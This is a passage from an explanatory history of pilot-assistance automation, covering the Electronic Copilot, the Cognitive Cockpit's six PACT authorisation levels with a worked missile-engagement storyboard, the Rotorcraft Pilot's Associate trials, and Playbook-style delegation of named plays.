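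Another remedy is to let the pilot restate the goal in the air. Thales' *AI-based Tactical Mission Planner* is an in-flight route-planning aid still in development. The pilot would give it broad intentions and priorities, such as how much risk to accept, instead of adjusting many cockpit settings. That should make an outdated priority easier to correct, though the pilot must first realise that it is outdated.

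### The cost of asking the pilot

An advice-only system does no direct harm when the pilot rejects a bad proposal or never looks at it. This is an advantage over a veto arrangement, in which the action goes ahead if the pilot is too distracted to stop it. The advantage matters most for the software Amalberti and Champigneux expected, which would often be useful and sometimes wrong.

This protection requires the pilot's attention. In the field study, pilots checked about every 20 to 30 seconds that the flight was going as they expected, and thought further ahead only once the aircraft was steady. A pilot has to judge each proposal between those checks. If that takes five seconds at 600 knots, the aircraft travels about 1.5 kilometres. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination* describes a related burden for crews, who may have to reconcile an autonomous system's way of representing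 space with their own.

In a simulated missile attack, the navigation software of Deblon and colleagues dropped the current segment, started an avoidance procedure and reassessed the mission. An advice-only system has to leave those steps to the pilot, which takes longer. The French designers accepted this delay to keep the decision with the pilot. The delay is easier to defend when choosing a route than when releasing flares at an incoming missile.

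Being free to refuse advice also helps only pilots who can tell when it is bad. Novices followed the heading display even though it had no authority over the aircraft. Amalberti and Champigneux concluded that intelligent guidance would probably have helped these novices, and it might well have pointed them back to their planned approach. But a novice who can't tell that a simple heading is wrong may also miss an error in more sophisticated guidance.

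The Electronic Copilot would only advise the pilot on controlling the aircraft, but it would have considerably more authority over the displays, where it would make some choices without asking. Dassault developed software to filter alarms, using the knowledge of about a dozen engineers, pilots and other experts on engines, electrics, hydraulics and brakes. Joubert and colleagues wanted the system to show only relevant information and offer a limited choice of actions. Designers would decide beforehand what the pilot needed to know, as with the delayed fire bell on some airliners.

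Researchers are still trying to find out whether advice saves pilots more effort than it requires. Stanford University (2026) describes an AI assistant, tested with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, that quickly finds relevant information for pilots in an emergency. FlightGlobal reports that in one trial, 24 student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 with and without the assistant so that researchers could compare their workload, decisions and ability to diagnose ambiguous failures.

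### What the project learned by 1994

In spring 1994 the French government funded a three-year phase to demonstrate the Electronic Copilot for a future version of the Rafale fighter. The team planned a ground simulation of strike and escort missions and did not require the software to meet strict real-time limits.

By then the designers had turned CERMA's research into rules. Pilots plan ahead, so an aid should help them to anticipate, whereas engineers tended to build aids that reacted to events. An aid should not pursue the best answer if the pilot has no time to understand it, and it should recognise its own limits. It should also adapt to how different pilots organise their work. This last rule is hard to reconcile with the decision to model one consistent expert, and the designers would have had to settle how much each pilot could change.

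Joubert and colleagues had also learned that interviews and questionnaires did not produce knowledge reliable enough to put into software. They concluded, partly from exchanges with Lockheed's Pilot's Associate team, that pilots had to test and correct that knowledge in a simulator. Rapid prototyping had produced promising programs, but it did not suit a large system that had to fit inside an aircraft. Five companies were building different parts, and the team feared ending up with "a collection of nice but incoherent functionalities", so they worked on a common language for exchanging plans and goals between the parts.

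The Electronic Copilot, like the Pilot's Associate, had to infer what the pilot intended. Joubert and colleagues expected this to be simpler if pilots prepared more detailed plans and procedures for each activity, like personalised checklists. If the plan noted that the pilot might add miles to lose time, the system could recognise the turn away from the route in the earlier example. But the more the system relies on the prepared plan to interpret the pilot's actions, the more likely it is to misinterpret a pilot who improvises.

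Hourlier, Grau and Amalberti (1999), in *The “Electronic Copilot,” a Human Factors Approach to Pilot Assistance*, reported that the exploratory programme was in its final stage. They reviewed what civil aviation could take from it, including the problems of certifying such a system and industry's readiness to build one. The DGA later chose Dassault for another programme, Man-Machine Teaming, which Dassault Aviation describes as work on AI for future air systems. Army Recognition's *Dassault invests 200m in Harmattan AI* reports that the Rafale's F5 version, due around the end of the decade, will use AI to help crews cope with too much information, as the Electronic Copilot was originally meant to do.

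## The British Cognitive Cockpit: six levels of authorisation and a missile engagement

The Cognitive Cockpit, a British project of the late 1990s, let the pilot set a separate limit on the computer's authority for each task. The computer might release decoys without asking but only suggest a turn. The French Electronic Copilot, by contrast, would only advise. The Ministry of Defence funded three years of work at the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) in Farnborough, which held a final demonstration in March 2001. Most of the team later moved to QinetiQ, a company formed from DERA.

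In *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 NATO symposium paper, Taylor, Brown and Dickson connect the project with the "Safety Net", a proposal researchers had considered since the late 1980s. The system would take control from a pilot who had lost consciousness under high g-forces or become spatially disoriented, which means having a wrong sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. The US Air Force attributed 60 deaths and about a fifth of its most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000 to spatial disorientation. Aircrew cautiously accepted the proposal, but the idea of overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell". The Cognitive Cockpit could avoid this objection because the pilot would authorise the computer's actions before the flight.

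### Watching the aircraft, the pilot and the plan

One of the software's three modules, the Situation Assessment Support System, monitored the aircraft and its surroundings, compared them with stored knowledge of tactics, and recommended actions. Its designers collected expert knowledge about the progress of the plan, the health of the aircraft, the attack, and how to counter threats with defensive aids and new routes. By 2002 they had demonstrated a working version that advised on defence and re-routing.

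The Cognition Monitor estimated the pilot's state from four kinds of evidence:

- physiological signals, such as brain activity, heart rate and breathing
- behaviour, such as where the pilot was looking and how they moved the controls
- the pilot's own ratings of how demanding a task felt
- the context, such as height, g-force and nearby threats

The monitor used these to estimate the load on the pilot's sight, hearing and hands, and the pilot's alertness, stress and current intention. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that accelerates with its nose down, which can feel like level flight because of how the inner ear responds. A pilot who looks outside will easily notice the error, but one who is studying a map may not. The monitor could combine the aircraft's attitude, the direction of the pilot's gaze and the brain activity typical of heavy visual work to estimate that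 the pilot was unlikely to notice.

The Tasking Interface Manager used the output of the other two modules. It tracked which tasks in the mission plan were pending, active or complete, and selected what to display and which tasks to automate, within limits set by the pilot. It also set how insistent each message was, on a five-step scale from "background" to "compelling". *The Cognitive Cockpit* (Kollmorgen, Schmorrow and colleagues, 2005) describes an American version of the system. If a pilot is searching the sky for a missile, that version's interface says "Deploy flares" aloud, because the pilot would probably miss a message on a display.

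### Six levels

The pilot set the limit for each task through PACT, which stands for Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks.

| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What the pilot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Has full authority and does the task |
| 1 | At Call | Advise, but only when asked | Has full authority, and asks for advice if it would help |
| 2 | Advisory | Advise without being asked | Accepts or rejects the advice, and acts |
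| 3 | In Support | Advise, and act if the pilot authorises it | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct Support | Announce an action and carry it out unless the pilot revokes it | Revokes the action |
| 5 | Automatic | Do the whole task | Interrupts |

Several of the level names come from army terms for categories of support, chosen to be familiar to military users. Levels 1 to 4 together form an "assisted" mode between full command and full automation.

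The French system would have stayed at level 2 for anything that affected the aircraft. Level 3 requires the pilot's consent and level 4 allows a veto, so if the pilot does not answer, the system acts only at level 4. The pilot can still interrupt at level 5, but the system may report only whether the function is on or off, whether it has failed and, if required, how well it is performing.

### Contracts, and four ways to set a level

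A contract in PACT is an advance agreement on a task's authorisation level and the conditions under which that level may change. Taylor and colleagues borrowed the word from aircrew who cooperate in air defence. They describe contracts as "binding agreements" through which the pilot keeps authority and gives the computer responsibility for performing tasks. Unlike a person who signs a contract, the computer cannot refuse the terms or answer for breaking them, so in practice a PACT contract is a standing order from the pilot.

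A task's level can come from four places:

- **A default.** The system uses the pilot's usual preference.
- **A choice before the flight.** The pilot sets the level while planning the mission.
- **A change during the flight.** The pilot uses switches on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or a spoken command.
- **An automatic rule.** The system changes the level when a condition occurs, according to rules that the pilot has agreed.

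The first three make the automation adaptable and the fourth makes it adaptive, although the pilot has approved the rule. Hicks and Ross's test pilots objected to changing levels in the air. An automatic rule removes that task, but the pilot then has to know that the level has changed.

### The chaff contract

Taylor and colleagues use chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar, to illustrate a contract. The default level for releasing chaff is 5, so the computer releases it automatically. If less than 30 per cent of the chaff remains, the level may drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1.

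As an invented example, suppose the aircraft carries 60 cartridges and each release uses six. After seven releases 18 cartridges remain, which is exactly 30 per cent, so the eighth release is still automatic. It leaves 12, or 20 per cent, and a lower level applies from the ninth release. At level 4 the computer announces the release and makes it unless the pilot objects. At level 2 it recommends a release, which the pilot has to make, and at level 0 it does nothing.

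This contract deals with a weakness of implied consent, because the pilot gets more say over the chaff as the stock runs down. The pilot can also predict this condition at the briefing and check it in flight by looking at a counter.

As published, though, the rule is incomplete because it permits three lower levels under one condition and gives no way to choose between them. A complete version might specify level 4 below 30 per cent, level 2 below 15 per cent and level 0 if the dispenser fails. Taylor and colleagues also do not explain why the contract excludes level 3. Many pilots would presumably want that level for a scarce resource, because the computer would ask first. The example may have been meant only to show how the display marks permitted and forbidden levels.

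### A missile engagement, step by step

The same paper includes a storyboard of a scripted mission that shows the levels in use. A fictional pilot called Dell is flying home alone, 100 to 300 feet above the ground at 450 knots, about five minutes after attacking an airfield. His warning receiver detects a missile launcher's radar, and the system produces an engagement plan with five steps, each with its own level. In the table, the effects of Dell's answers are taken from the timeline for the first three steps and follow from the definitions of the levels for the last two.

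| Step | Level | If Dell accepts | If Dell refuses | If Dell does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start jamming the radar | 3 | The system starts jamming | No jamming | The option expires, with no jamming |
| Turn side-on to the radar | 2 | Dell flies the turn, following cues | No turn | The option expires, with no turn |
| Release chaff | 5, then 4 when stocks fall below 30 per cent | At level 4, the system releases it | At level 4, the system cancels the release | The system releases it at either level |
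| Launch a decoy | 3 | The system launches it | No launch | No launch |
| Stop jamming | 5 | The system does not ask | Dell can interrupt | The system stops jamming |

Dell accepts the jamming and the turn. The system displays "Auto Chaff" and makes the first release at level 5. The stock then falls below 30 per cent, so the next message is "About to Chaff", and the system releases the chaff unless Dell stops it. A few seconds earlier, a lack of response would have prevented the jamming.

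Nine seconds after the first warning, the system reports that the chaff has failed, and Dell looks down to restart the chaff power supply. A missile is now approaching, and the system releases flares at authorisation level 5. The Cognition Monitor detects that Dell is still looking at the chaff controls, so the system repeats a spoken warning at its most insistent setting until he acknowledges it.

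The system also begins an automatic evasive manoeuvre at level 5, which allows the computer to start without the pilot's approval and the pilot to take over. Five seconds before the expected impact, Dell interrupts the manoeuvre and flies his own. The aircraft's infrared countermeasures set off the missile 200 metres away. The script does not show whether Dell was right to interrupt, because the countermeasures might have saved the aircraft during either manoeuvre.

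An interruption works only if the computer gives up control as soon as the pilot moves the stick, which the autopilot at Nagoya did not do. Taylor and colleagues do not describe how the handover would work during a hard turn. Hicks and Ross's test pilots might have objected to the automatic manoeuvre even if they could override it.

Seven seconds after the chaff failure, a missile radar locks on to Dell's aircraft. The system jams it at level 4 and cues another turn at level 2. A second missile explodes close enough to shake the aircraft. A fuel leak and other faults leave Dell with less than his minimum fuel and unable to fly above 20,000 feet.

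The mission plan allows the system only to advise on a new route home, which is level 2 authorisation. The system offers two routes and recommends one. Dell asks by voice for details of both and accepts the recommended one, which requires a climb to 20,000 feet and a new heading. The system also suggests dropping the external fuel tanks, but he does not respond.

### Reduced pilot capacity

Dell keeps looking down at the route information. He has neither climbed nor turned, and the aircraft is losing height. The Cognition Monitor estimates he is under stress and has a heavy visual workload. The system combines these signs and changes five levels, following rules Dell agreed during planning.

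| Task | Old level | New level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 1 | 2 |
| Ground collision avoidance | 2 | 3 |
| Jamming | 3 | 4 |
| Flares | 3 | 4 |
| Missile avoidance manoeuvre | 3 | 2 |

The flight control system can now offer advice unasked, and it prompts Dell to check his altitude. The collision avoidance system can now act if he authorises it. After a second prompt to check the flight plan, Dell starts the climb and turns on to the new heading. The system then changes the three defensive levels, because the new route crosses an area covered by another missile system.

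At the new levels, the computer can use jamming and flares unless Dell objects. The avoidance manoeuvre drops from level 3 to level 2 because fuel is short, so Dell has to fly it himself and can no longer authorise the computer to do it. This may stop an overloaded pilot from approving a wasteful turn without thinking about fuel. But it also gives more work to a pilot the system has just classed as less capable, and at level 3 he could have saved the same fuel by refusing the manoeuvre.

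The timing is also a difficulty, because the defensive levels rise after Dell has answered two prompts and started to follow the new route, which is some evidence that he can cope. He agreed at the briefing that the levels should change after such an episode, but the storyboard contains no rule for changing them back.

### Is silence consent?

At level 4, the system treats the pilot's silence as permission. It raises jamming and flares to this level because it estimates that the pilot is less able to respond, which is when silence is least informative. If a rested pilot sees "About to Chaff" and leaves the button alone, that is reasonable evidence of agreement, but an overloaded pilot may not have noticed the message.

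That does not make level 4 a bad choice. Let *q* be the chance that the pilot would want the release if there were time to think, and *m* the chance that the pilot fails to answer in time. Assume that any answer the pilot does give is correct. Then

P(system withholds a release the pilot wants at level 3) = *q* × *m*

P(system makes a release the pilot does not want at level 4) = (1 − *q*) × *m*

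Suppose that *q* is 0.9, and that a calm pilot misses 10 per cent of messages while an overloaded one misses 60 per cent. These invented figures give the following chances of a mistake:

| Pilot | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 9% | 1% |
| Overloaded | 54% | 6% |

Level 4 causes fewer mistakes for both pilots, and the difference is much larger for the overloaded one. The two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful, however. If an unwanted release does *h* times as much harm as a missing one, level 4 is better when

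(1 − *q*) × *h* < *q*

With *q* at 0.9, that means *h* must be below 9. The chance of a missed message, *m*, does not appear in this condition, so the pilot's workload affects how much the choice of level matters, but not which level is better. The better level depends on how often the pilot would want the action and how much harm each mistake would do.

Both can be estimated at the briefing. The case for level 4 therefore rests on the pilot's decision there, and the pilot's silence in the air adds almost nothing to it. It is more accurate to say that the pilot authorised the action beforehand, with a chance to cancel, than that the pilot consented to it while overloaded. A pilot who accepted a default at the briefing without considering the question has given much weaker authority.

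The same reasoning applies to a pilot who cannot respond at all. For pilots who know that they are disoriented but cannot overcome it, Taylor and colleagues propose moving flight recovery and the other critical systems to level 4. They describe automating such functions with "implicit or explicit pilot consent". Level 4 allows the pilot to revoke the action, but an unconscious pilot cannot do so, and level 4 then works like level 5. Some fighters now recover automatically in this way when a collision with the ground is imminent.

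### Who answers for a wrong estimate?

If the system mistakes an alert pilot for an overloaded one, it starts taking actions that the pilot expected to approve first. If it misses an overload, it leaves the levels at 3, and proposals expire while the pilot is looking elsewhere.

Most of the signs in the storyboard have an innocent explanation. Dell was looking down at route details that he had asked for. He might have ignored the suggestion about the fuel tanks because he was choosing a route, or because he disagreed with it. In their table, Taylor and colleagues rate the Cognition Monitor's evidence as weak when a pilot is disoriented without knowing it, as in the storyboard, and as supporting no clear conclusion about whether to intervene. The strongest sign was the loss of height, which the system could measure without monitoring the pilot.

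A contract could use that sign directly, for example by raising an authorisation level if the aircraft descends without a command and the pilot does not answer a call within five seconds. The pilot could prevent the change by answering. Zenyuh and colleagues preferred observable triggers of this kind.

Taylor and colleagues do not discuss who would answer for a wrong estimate. If people should be accountable only for decisions they had the information to make, the pilot can answer for agreeing that flares should go to level 4 when capacity is reduced, but not fairly for the system's finding that it was reduced, because no pilot could check an interpretation of brain signals during a missile attack. Responsibility for that finding lies with the people who designed the monitor and those who approved it.

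There were good reasons to doubt such monitors. In Aviation Today's *Empathetic Avionics* (2005), Richard Edwards of Boeing complained that many sensors could show only a problem or no problem, but a system needed to detect trouble before it became serious. He called it a "leap of faith" to assume that measurements from simple laboratory tasks would carry over to complex ones. Kollmorgen's team kept the structure of the British system but replaced its equipment for measuring the pilot's state, partly because they thought it needed overly complex training for each individual. More recently, *Adaptive Cockpit Technology Roadmapping* proposed a similar arrangement that would simplify the display or provide automated help with some tasks when the pilot showed signs of stress, confusion or delayed responses.

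Some pilots may object to the arrangement even if the estimates are good. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* argues that airline flights are safe in unpredictable conditions because the pilot decides independently. A pilot is less independent when their authorisations depend on a machine's estimate of their mental state. However, a fighter pilot who might lose consciousness under high g-forces has more reason to accept this than an airline captain.

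### Remembering the contracts

The storyboard covers about a minute and a half and assigns levels to roughly a dozen tasks. Several conditions may change the level of each task. With only four conditions, such as low stocks, low fuel, an approaching missile and reduced pilot capacity, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each task, and 192 for twelve tasks. Most would never matter, and one rule could cover many of them, but somebody has to check that the rules do not conflict. For example, if chaff is low and the pilot is overloaded, one sensible rule lowers the level for chaff and another raises it, so the contract must specify which rule takes precedence. Taylor and colleagues describe the plans agreed by the pilot as "provably correct", but they do not publish a proof.

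The storyboard itself is hard to follow on this point. The system releases flares at level 5 during the first missile attack, but less than a minute later the text gives the planned level for flares in this part of the mission as 3. Jamming is at level 3 for the first radar and level 4 for the next, and then rises "from 3 to 4" when Dell's capacity falls. There may be unstated conditions, or separate tasks with similar names. A reader with the whole script cannot tell, and a pilot flying at 450 knots would be much less likely to work it out.

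PACT allows the pilot to set one level for a group of related tasks, which reduces what there is to remember, and other researchers made calling such groups by name the main method of delegation. Taylor and colleagues also include several safeguards for a pilot who has forgotten a contract:

- The system announces each change of level.
- A page on the cockpit display automatically shows the new levels for the defensive aids.
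- The pilot can ask for the reason for a change.
- The pilot can override any of the automatic changes.

These safeguards are useful if the pilot has time to use them, but in the storyboard the system sends five notices of changed levels just after estimating that he is overloaded. When Dell asks why the levels have changed, the answer is "Reduced pilot capacity - SD countermeasure" (SD is spatial disorientation). This gives the system's conclusion without the evidence for it, so Dell can disagree but cannot tell where any error lies. It also doesn't explain why the avoidance manoeuvre went down to level 2, which was because of fuel. A better answer would give the cause of each change, for example "Flares 4: no reply to two calls" and "Manoeuvre 2: low fuel".

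The system stores the full details of each contract. A control-station display built for the demonstration showed the default and the permitted alternatives for every task. A pilot could study such a display before take-off but would have little opportunity to read it during an attack.

Penney interviewed Helen Dudfield, who helped to lead DERA's cockpit work, for *Increasing volumes of data means pilots must be helped to make decisions*. She said that operators performed better when they had more ways to do a task, but that they had to understand the system's logic, or automatic changes to the display could confuse and distract them. PACT gives the pilot many options, and each one adds to the logic that the pilot has to understand.

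### What the demonstration and trials found

DERA demonstrated the system to the Ministry of Defence on 23 March 2001. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a Royal Air Force test pilot, repeatedly and successfully flew the scripted events in the simulator, including the missile engagement, the fuel emergency and the choice of a new route. The demonstration also seems to have ended with reduced pilot capacity and changes to the defensive levels. Taylor and colleagues added the disorientation later, for their 2002 paper, so the changes that respond to it are a proposal.

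The demonstration showed that the modules could work together and a skilled pilot could use them in a fast sequence of events. This was an advance on the early Pilot's Associate demonstrations, which did not run in real time. The team had designed the mission to be too difficult for a pilot without such help, but the paper reports no comparison flights without it.

One test pilot's responses also cannot show how other pilots would respond. O'Dell had given the project operational advice, and after several runs he knew which messages to expect, so his silence at level 4 would probably have meant that he agreed. To find out how often pilots stay silent because they missed a message, researchers would need to send unexpected messages to pilots who had not rehearsed the mission, include some proposals that the pilots should refuse, and ask them afterwards what they had noticed. Olson and Sarter's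 experiment with airline pilots tested consent in a similar way.

QinetiQ later ran a larger trial, which Aviation Today describes briefly. Six pilots each flew six air-to-ground missions in the simulator. They chose their levels of automation while planning, and the system raised the levels as their measured workload increased. It could then operate the defensive aids, switch on the targeting pod or set the master arm switch, which makes the weapons ready for use. Blair Dickson, the principal investigator, said that the help seemed to have improved survivability, but that more trials were needed to confirm this.

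Even a clear improvement would not have shown that PACT was responsible, because the pilots received the automated aids, the levels they had chosen and the automatic changes based on workload all at once. A test of PACT itself would give every pilot the same aids and vary only the authority, for example by comparing consent, veto and levels that change with workload. It would need to count unwanted actions as well as survivals.

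The US Navy's trial was simpler and closest to level 3, because the pilot had to approve every action. Up to eight people flew eight simulated missions of equal difficulty, four with the aids and four without. They had ten minutes to find and destroy up to four tanks while avoiding missiles. In results from the unfinished trial, targeting increased by 200 per cent and there were no attacks on friendly forces. If those results held up, they would suggest that aids can help a great deal even when the pilot must approve every action. The trial did not test whether letting the pilot veto actions instead would work better.

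Kollmorgen and colleagues also did not know whether aids should respond to the pilot's state or simply stay on all the time. Constant help might have its own drawbacks, and they planned experiments to measure them. They had made good progress in working out when to start helping a pilot, but were less sure when to stop. If an aid reduces the pilot's workload, the drop may trigger the monitor to withdraw the aid. The workload then rises and the aid returns, which they call a "yo-yo effect".

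Suppose, for example, that a pilot's workload is 85 out of 100 and the aid reduces it by 20. If the aid starts above 80 and stops below 80, it lowers the workload to 65 and stops, the workload returns to 85, and the aid starts again. If it stops only below 60, it stays on until the workload without help would be under 80. The gap between the starting and stopping limits must therefore be at least as large as the aid's effect, which will differ between pilots and tasks. QinetiQ was investigating another solution, in which the system would predict the pilot's next actions and withdraw its help during a quiet period.

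## The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate and the delegation of named plays

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was a US Army programme of the 1990s to build an associate system for two-seat attack and scout helicopters. Like the Cognitive Cockpit, it adjusted its help without waiting for an order, but it estimated what the crew were trying to do rather than how well they were coping. It displayed this estimate so that the crew could correct it. Boeing led the work under an $80 million contract. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) describes it as the Army's largest research and development programme for much of its duration.

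Christopher Miller, one of the Honeywell engineers who wrote about the Pilot's Associate in 1994, also worked on the helicopter system. He and his colleagues then developed another approach, in which the pilot states an intention by calling a play, a named template of coordinated tasks that the pilot can adjust and delegate as a unit.

### How the system inferred the crew's task

*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes a helicopter in which a layer of software connected advanced but conventional sensors, radios and targeting equipment. The software combined the sensor data, assessed the battlefield and the aircraft's health, and ran six planners for routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. Its Cockpit Information Manager selected what each crew member saw.

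The manager used a task network, a model of every task the crew could perform in the helicopter and the different ways of doing each one. Before take-off, the network was tailored to the mission plan. In flight, tasks were marked as active or complete in response to events and the crew's actions. If the sensors detected an unexpected enemy, for example, the task "Actions on Contact" became active. This task could include moving out of sight, scanning the area and sending a report.

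Sensors could not detect some events, such as rifle fire, so the software also compared the crew's behaviour with stored patterns. If the pilot turned sharply, swung a weapon round and made a radio call, it could infer that the crew were under fire and activate the same task.

The displays then changed to suit the task. The map zoomed in on the threat, and threat symbols replaced the route symbols. If the crew decided to attack, a weapons page might replace the copilot's flight page. A wrong inference could therefore remove information that a crew member was using.

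Four small illuminated buttons on each instrument panel showed the system's inferences about the phase of the mission and the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the system itself. A crew member could press a button to replace a wrongly inferred task with the right one. Miller and Dorneich compare this to telling a human copilot that you do not intend to attack and want them to stop helping you do so. The crew could also use a page called TAILOR to switch off any of the display functions before or during the flight. The buttons were more precise because one correction gave all the display functions the right task and left them running.

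The designers also wanted the system to share out tasks. For a contact report, the crew might approve three arrangements in advance: the copilot writes it, the system writes it and the copilot approves it, or the system sends it alone. The system would then choose among these, weighing the crew's preferences against their workload. The crew would have known only the range of possible arrangements, whereas a PACT contract names the condition that changes a level. The team ran out of time and money before it could include this function in the simulator trial, so the trial tested the system's authority over displays but not over tasks.

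### Trials in the simulator and in flight

Four two-pilot crews flew the system in Boeing's simulator at Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Over two weeks, each pilot had about 14 hours of classroom training and 11 hours in the simulator. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, half of them with the associate software and half without. The helicopter had the same advanced equipment both times, so the comparison isolated the effect of the software. *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) compared that equipment with a more basic set in another simulation for the programme.

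The pilots rated their workload at 57 out of 100 without the software and 46 with it. Their ratings of time pressure fell from 62 to 46. They also rated their mission effectiveness about half a point higher on a five-point scale, but their ratings of their own performance on the separate workload questionnaire did not clearly change.

The pilots said that the system frequently recognised when they were reacting to an enemy, but that it sometimes, though not often, activated that task when they meant to fly on past. They occasionally had to correct the displays. Even so, most found the four buttons of considerable use, and all eight left every display function switched on throughout the full missions.

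Miller suggests that pilots tolerated the mistakes because the system was predictable and they could see what it had inferred. That is plausible, but no crew flew without the buttons for comparison. The software also inferred intent for only one task, Actions on Contact. A system that inferred intent for dozens of tasks would have many more chances to be wrong and would give the crew more to check. The published results are the pilots' opinions, because the team was still analysing the performance measurements.

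The trial casts some doubt on surveys such as Hicks and Ross's, in which pilots judged a system they had never used. Miller and Dorneich found that even a short time with a real associate often led users to abandon their first ideas about how they wanted to work with one.

The Army then flew the system in a modified AH-64D Apache Longbow. The Pilot's Associate programme had never flown its fighter system. Boeing (1999) reported more than 91 sorties in two months at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. According to the company, the system could start actions on contact by itself, but the pilot could accept or reject anything it suggested. Boeing reported no crew ratings or comparison flights, so its account is evidence that the software worked in a helicopter, but not that it improved crew performance.

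The journalist Lopez reported in Flight International that the Army planned to install the system in upgraded Apaches. Boeing also intended to put it in the ground station for an uncrewed combat aircraft, where the operator would use it to plan routes and missions.

### Calling a play

Uncrewed aircraft made the need for a quick way to give instructions more urgent. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, noted that each uncrewed aircraft flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers. DARPA wanted one person to control five or more of these aircraft, possibly while also flying an aircraft.

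The team took its solution from sport. A quarterback can call a play without specifying each player's movements because the players have all learned it, and each adapts his part to what the opponents do. Playbook, the team's tasking interface, gave a human and a planning program the same kind of shared knowledge through a hierarchical task model. In this model, a ground attack consists of flying in, attacking the target and flying out, and may also include suppressing air defences. Each of these tasks divides into smaller ones.

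The operator and the planner build a plan as follows:

1. The operator chooses a play.
2. The operator fills in the details that the play requires, such as a place.
3. If there is time, the operator adds constraints, for example by requiring one aircraft or forbidding another.
4. The operator hands the unfinished plan to the planner.
5. The planner completes it within the constraints, or reports why it cannot.

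In the prototype, an operator could produce a plan for attacking an airfield with as few as five selections. The team often required a human to supply details such as the target, even when the planner could have chosen them.

Playbook's task model resembles the helicopter's task network, but the helicopter system used its network to infer the crew's purpose from their actions. With Playbook, the operator states the purpose and the software uses the model to work out the actions. The software therefore doesn't have to guess what the operator intends, though it can still choose actions that the operator dislikes.

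### One reconnaissance at three depths

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) shows how an operator can order the same flight over a target with one command, with a few intermediate-level commands, or waypoint by waypoint. An invented example applies the idea to route reconnaissance. A helicopter pilot has two uncrewed aircraft, one at each end of a 30-kilometre road, and wants pictures of the whole road.

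| Instruction | What the pilot fixes | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Reconnoitre the road" | The task and the road | The number of aircraft, their paths, heights and speeds, and how to use the cameras |
| "Reconnoitre the road with one aircraft, stay south of it, and finish within 12 minutes" | The task, the road, the number of aircraft, the side and the time limit | Which aircraft to send, and its path, height, speed and camera settings within those limits |
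| "Fly through these eight points at these heights and speeds, with the camera on from the second to the seventh" | The aircraft, the path, heights and speeds, and when to film | The control movements that keep the aircraft on the path |

Suppose that the camera takes clear pictures only at speeds up to 130 kilometres an hour. For the second instruction, the planner calculates

shortest time with one aircraft = 30 ÷ 130 × 60 = 13.8 minutes

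It therefore reports that it cannot meet the 12-minute limit. The pilot can allow more time or a second aircraft. With two aircraft, each covers 15 kilometres and they finish in 6.9 minutes.

Given only the shortest instruction, the system might have sent both aircraft at once. That would be a good choice unless the pilot was counting on one of them to watch for threats elsewhere. With the longest instruction, the planner could still warn that a speed was too high for the camera, but the pilot would have to rework the points.

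Miller and colleagues state that a person who calls a play authorises any variation of the tasks its name covers. This is clearer than the "implied consent" that Emerson and Reising proposed for the electronic crewmember, because designers have written down the variations and operators can learn them. But a pilot who calls "reconnoitre" after forgetting that it permits low flight over a village has still authorised that flight. Pilots can reduce this risk by adding constraints, which takes time, or by practising a few plays until they know them well.

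The US Army tried plays with real aircraft in California in May 2011. One operator directed a Boeing ScanEagle, a small uncrewed helicopter and two simulated aircraft, using plays for scouting routes, supporting a convoy and helping troops in contact with an enemy. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* applies a similar method to pilots who give high-level tasks to the uncrewed aircraft flying with them.

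### Experiments on delegation

The best-known tests of Playbook used RoboFlag, a computer game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants controlled up to eight simulated robots against a team of the same size. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays, direct robots manually from point to point, or do both.

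In the first experiment, the delegation interface helped participants win more often and finish sooner against opponents that switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did better when they could use both plays and manual control than when they had only one, although their workload rose slightly. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed a command could be and whether it could apply to several robots at once. The more flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

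Choosing how to give an instruction takes attention, and the participants may have had none left for it when the advantage disappeared with eight robots. This matters for a pilot, who would also be flying an aircraft, whereas the participants had nothing else to do.

These experiments mainly measured success, time and workload, so they show little about whether the robots surprised the people in charge of them. Later work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory is more directly relevant to this question. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes IMPACT, a system that lets one operator control air, ground and sea vehicles. If the operator calls a play to watch a building, one program recommends a vehicle based on its travel time and fuel, and another plans the route.

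In an evaluation of IMPACT's task display, operators had to open too many layers to find important details about what a vehicle was doing. The designers kept all the functions but moved those details to the top level. Operators who leave details out of an instruction still need to see some of them, or they may not notice if the vehicle does something unwanted.

### Who should change the level?

Playbook is adaptable, because the human decides how much to delegate, whereas the helicopter associate was largely adaptive, because it changed the displays according to its own inferences. Miller worked on both and came to prefer the adaptable kind. Miller and Parasuraman argue in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that delegating to automation as people delegate to one another avoids many of the problems of adaptive systems. Miller and Dorneich warn designers against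 relying too heavily on an operator's inferred state or intentions. They argue that highly trained people in danger resent and will resist losing control, and that automation is very rarely reliable enough to justify taking control from them.

The main argument against delegation comes from William Rouse, who argues that instructing an aid takes too much attention. Plays weaken this argument because they shorten the instructions. If entering a waypoint takes five seconds, entering eight takes 40, while choosing a play and a road might take six, which is still too long when a missile is five seconds away.

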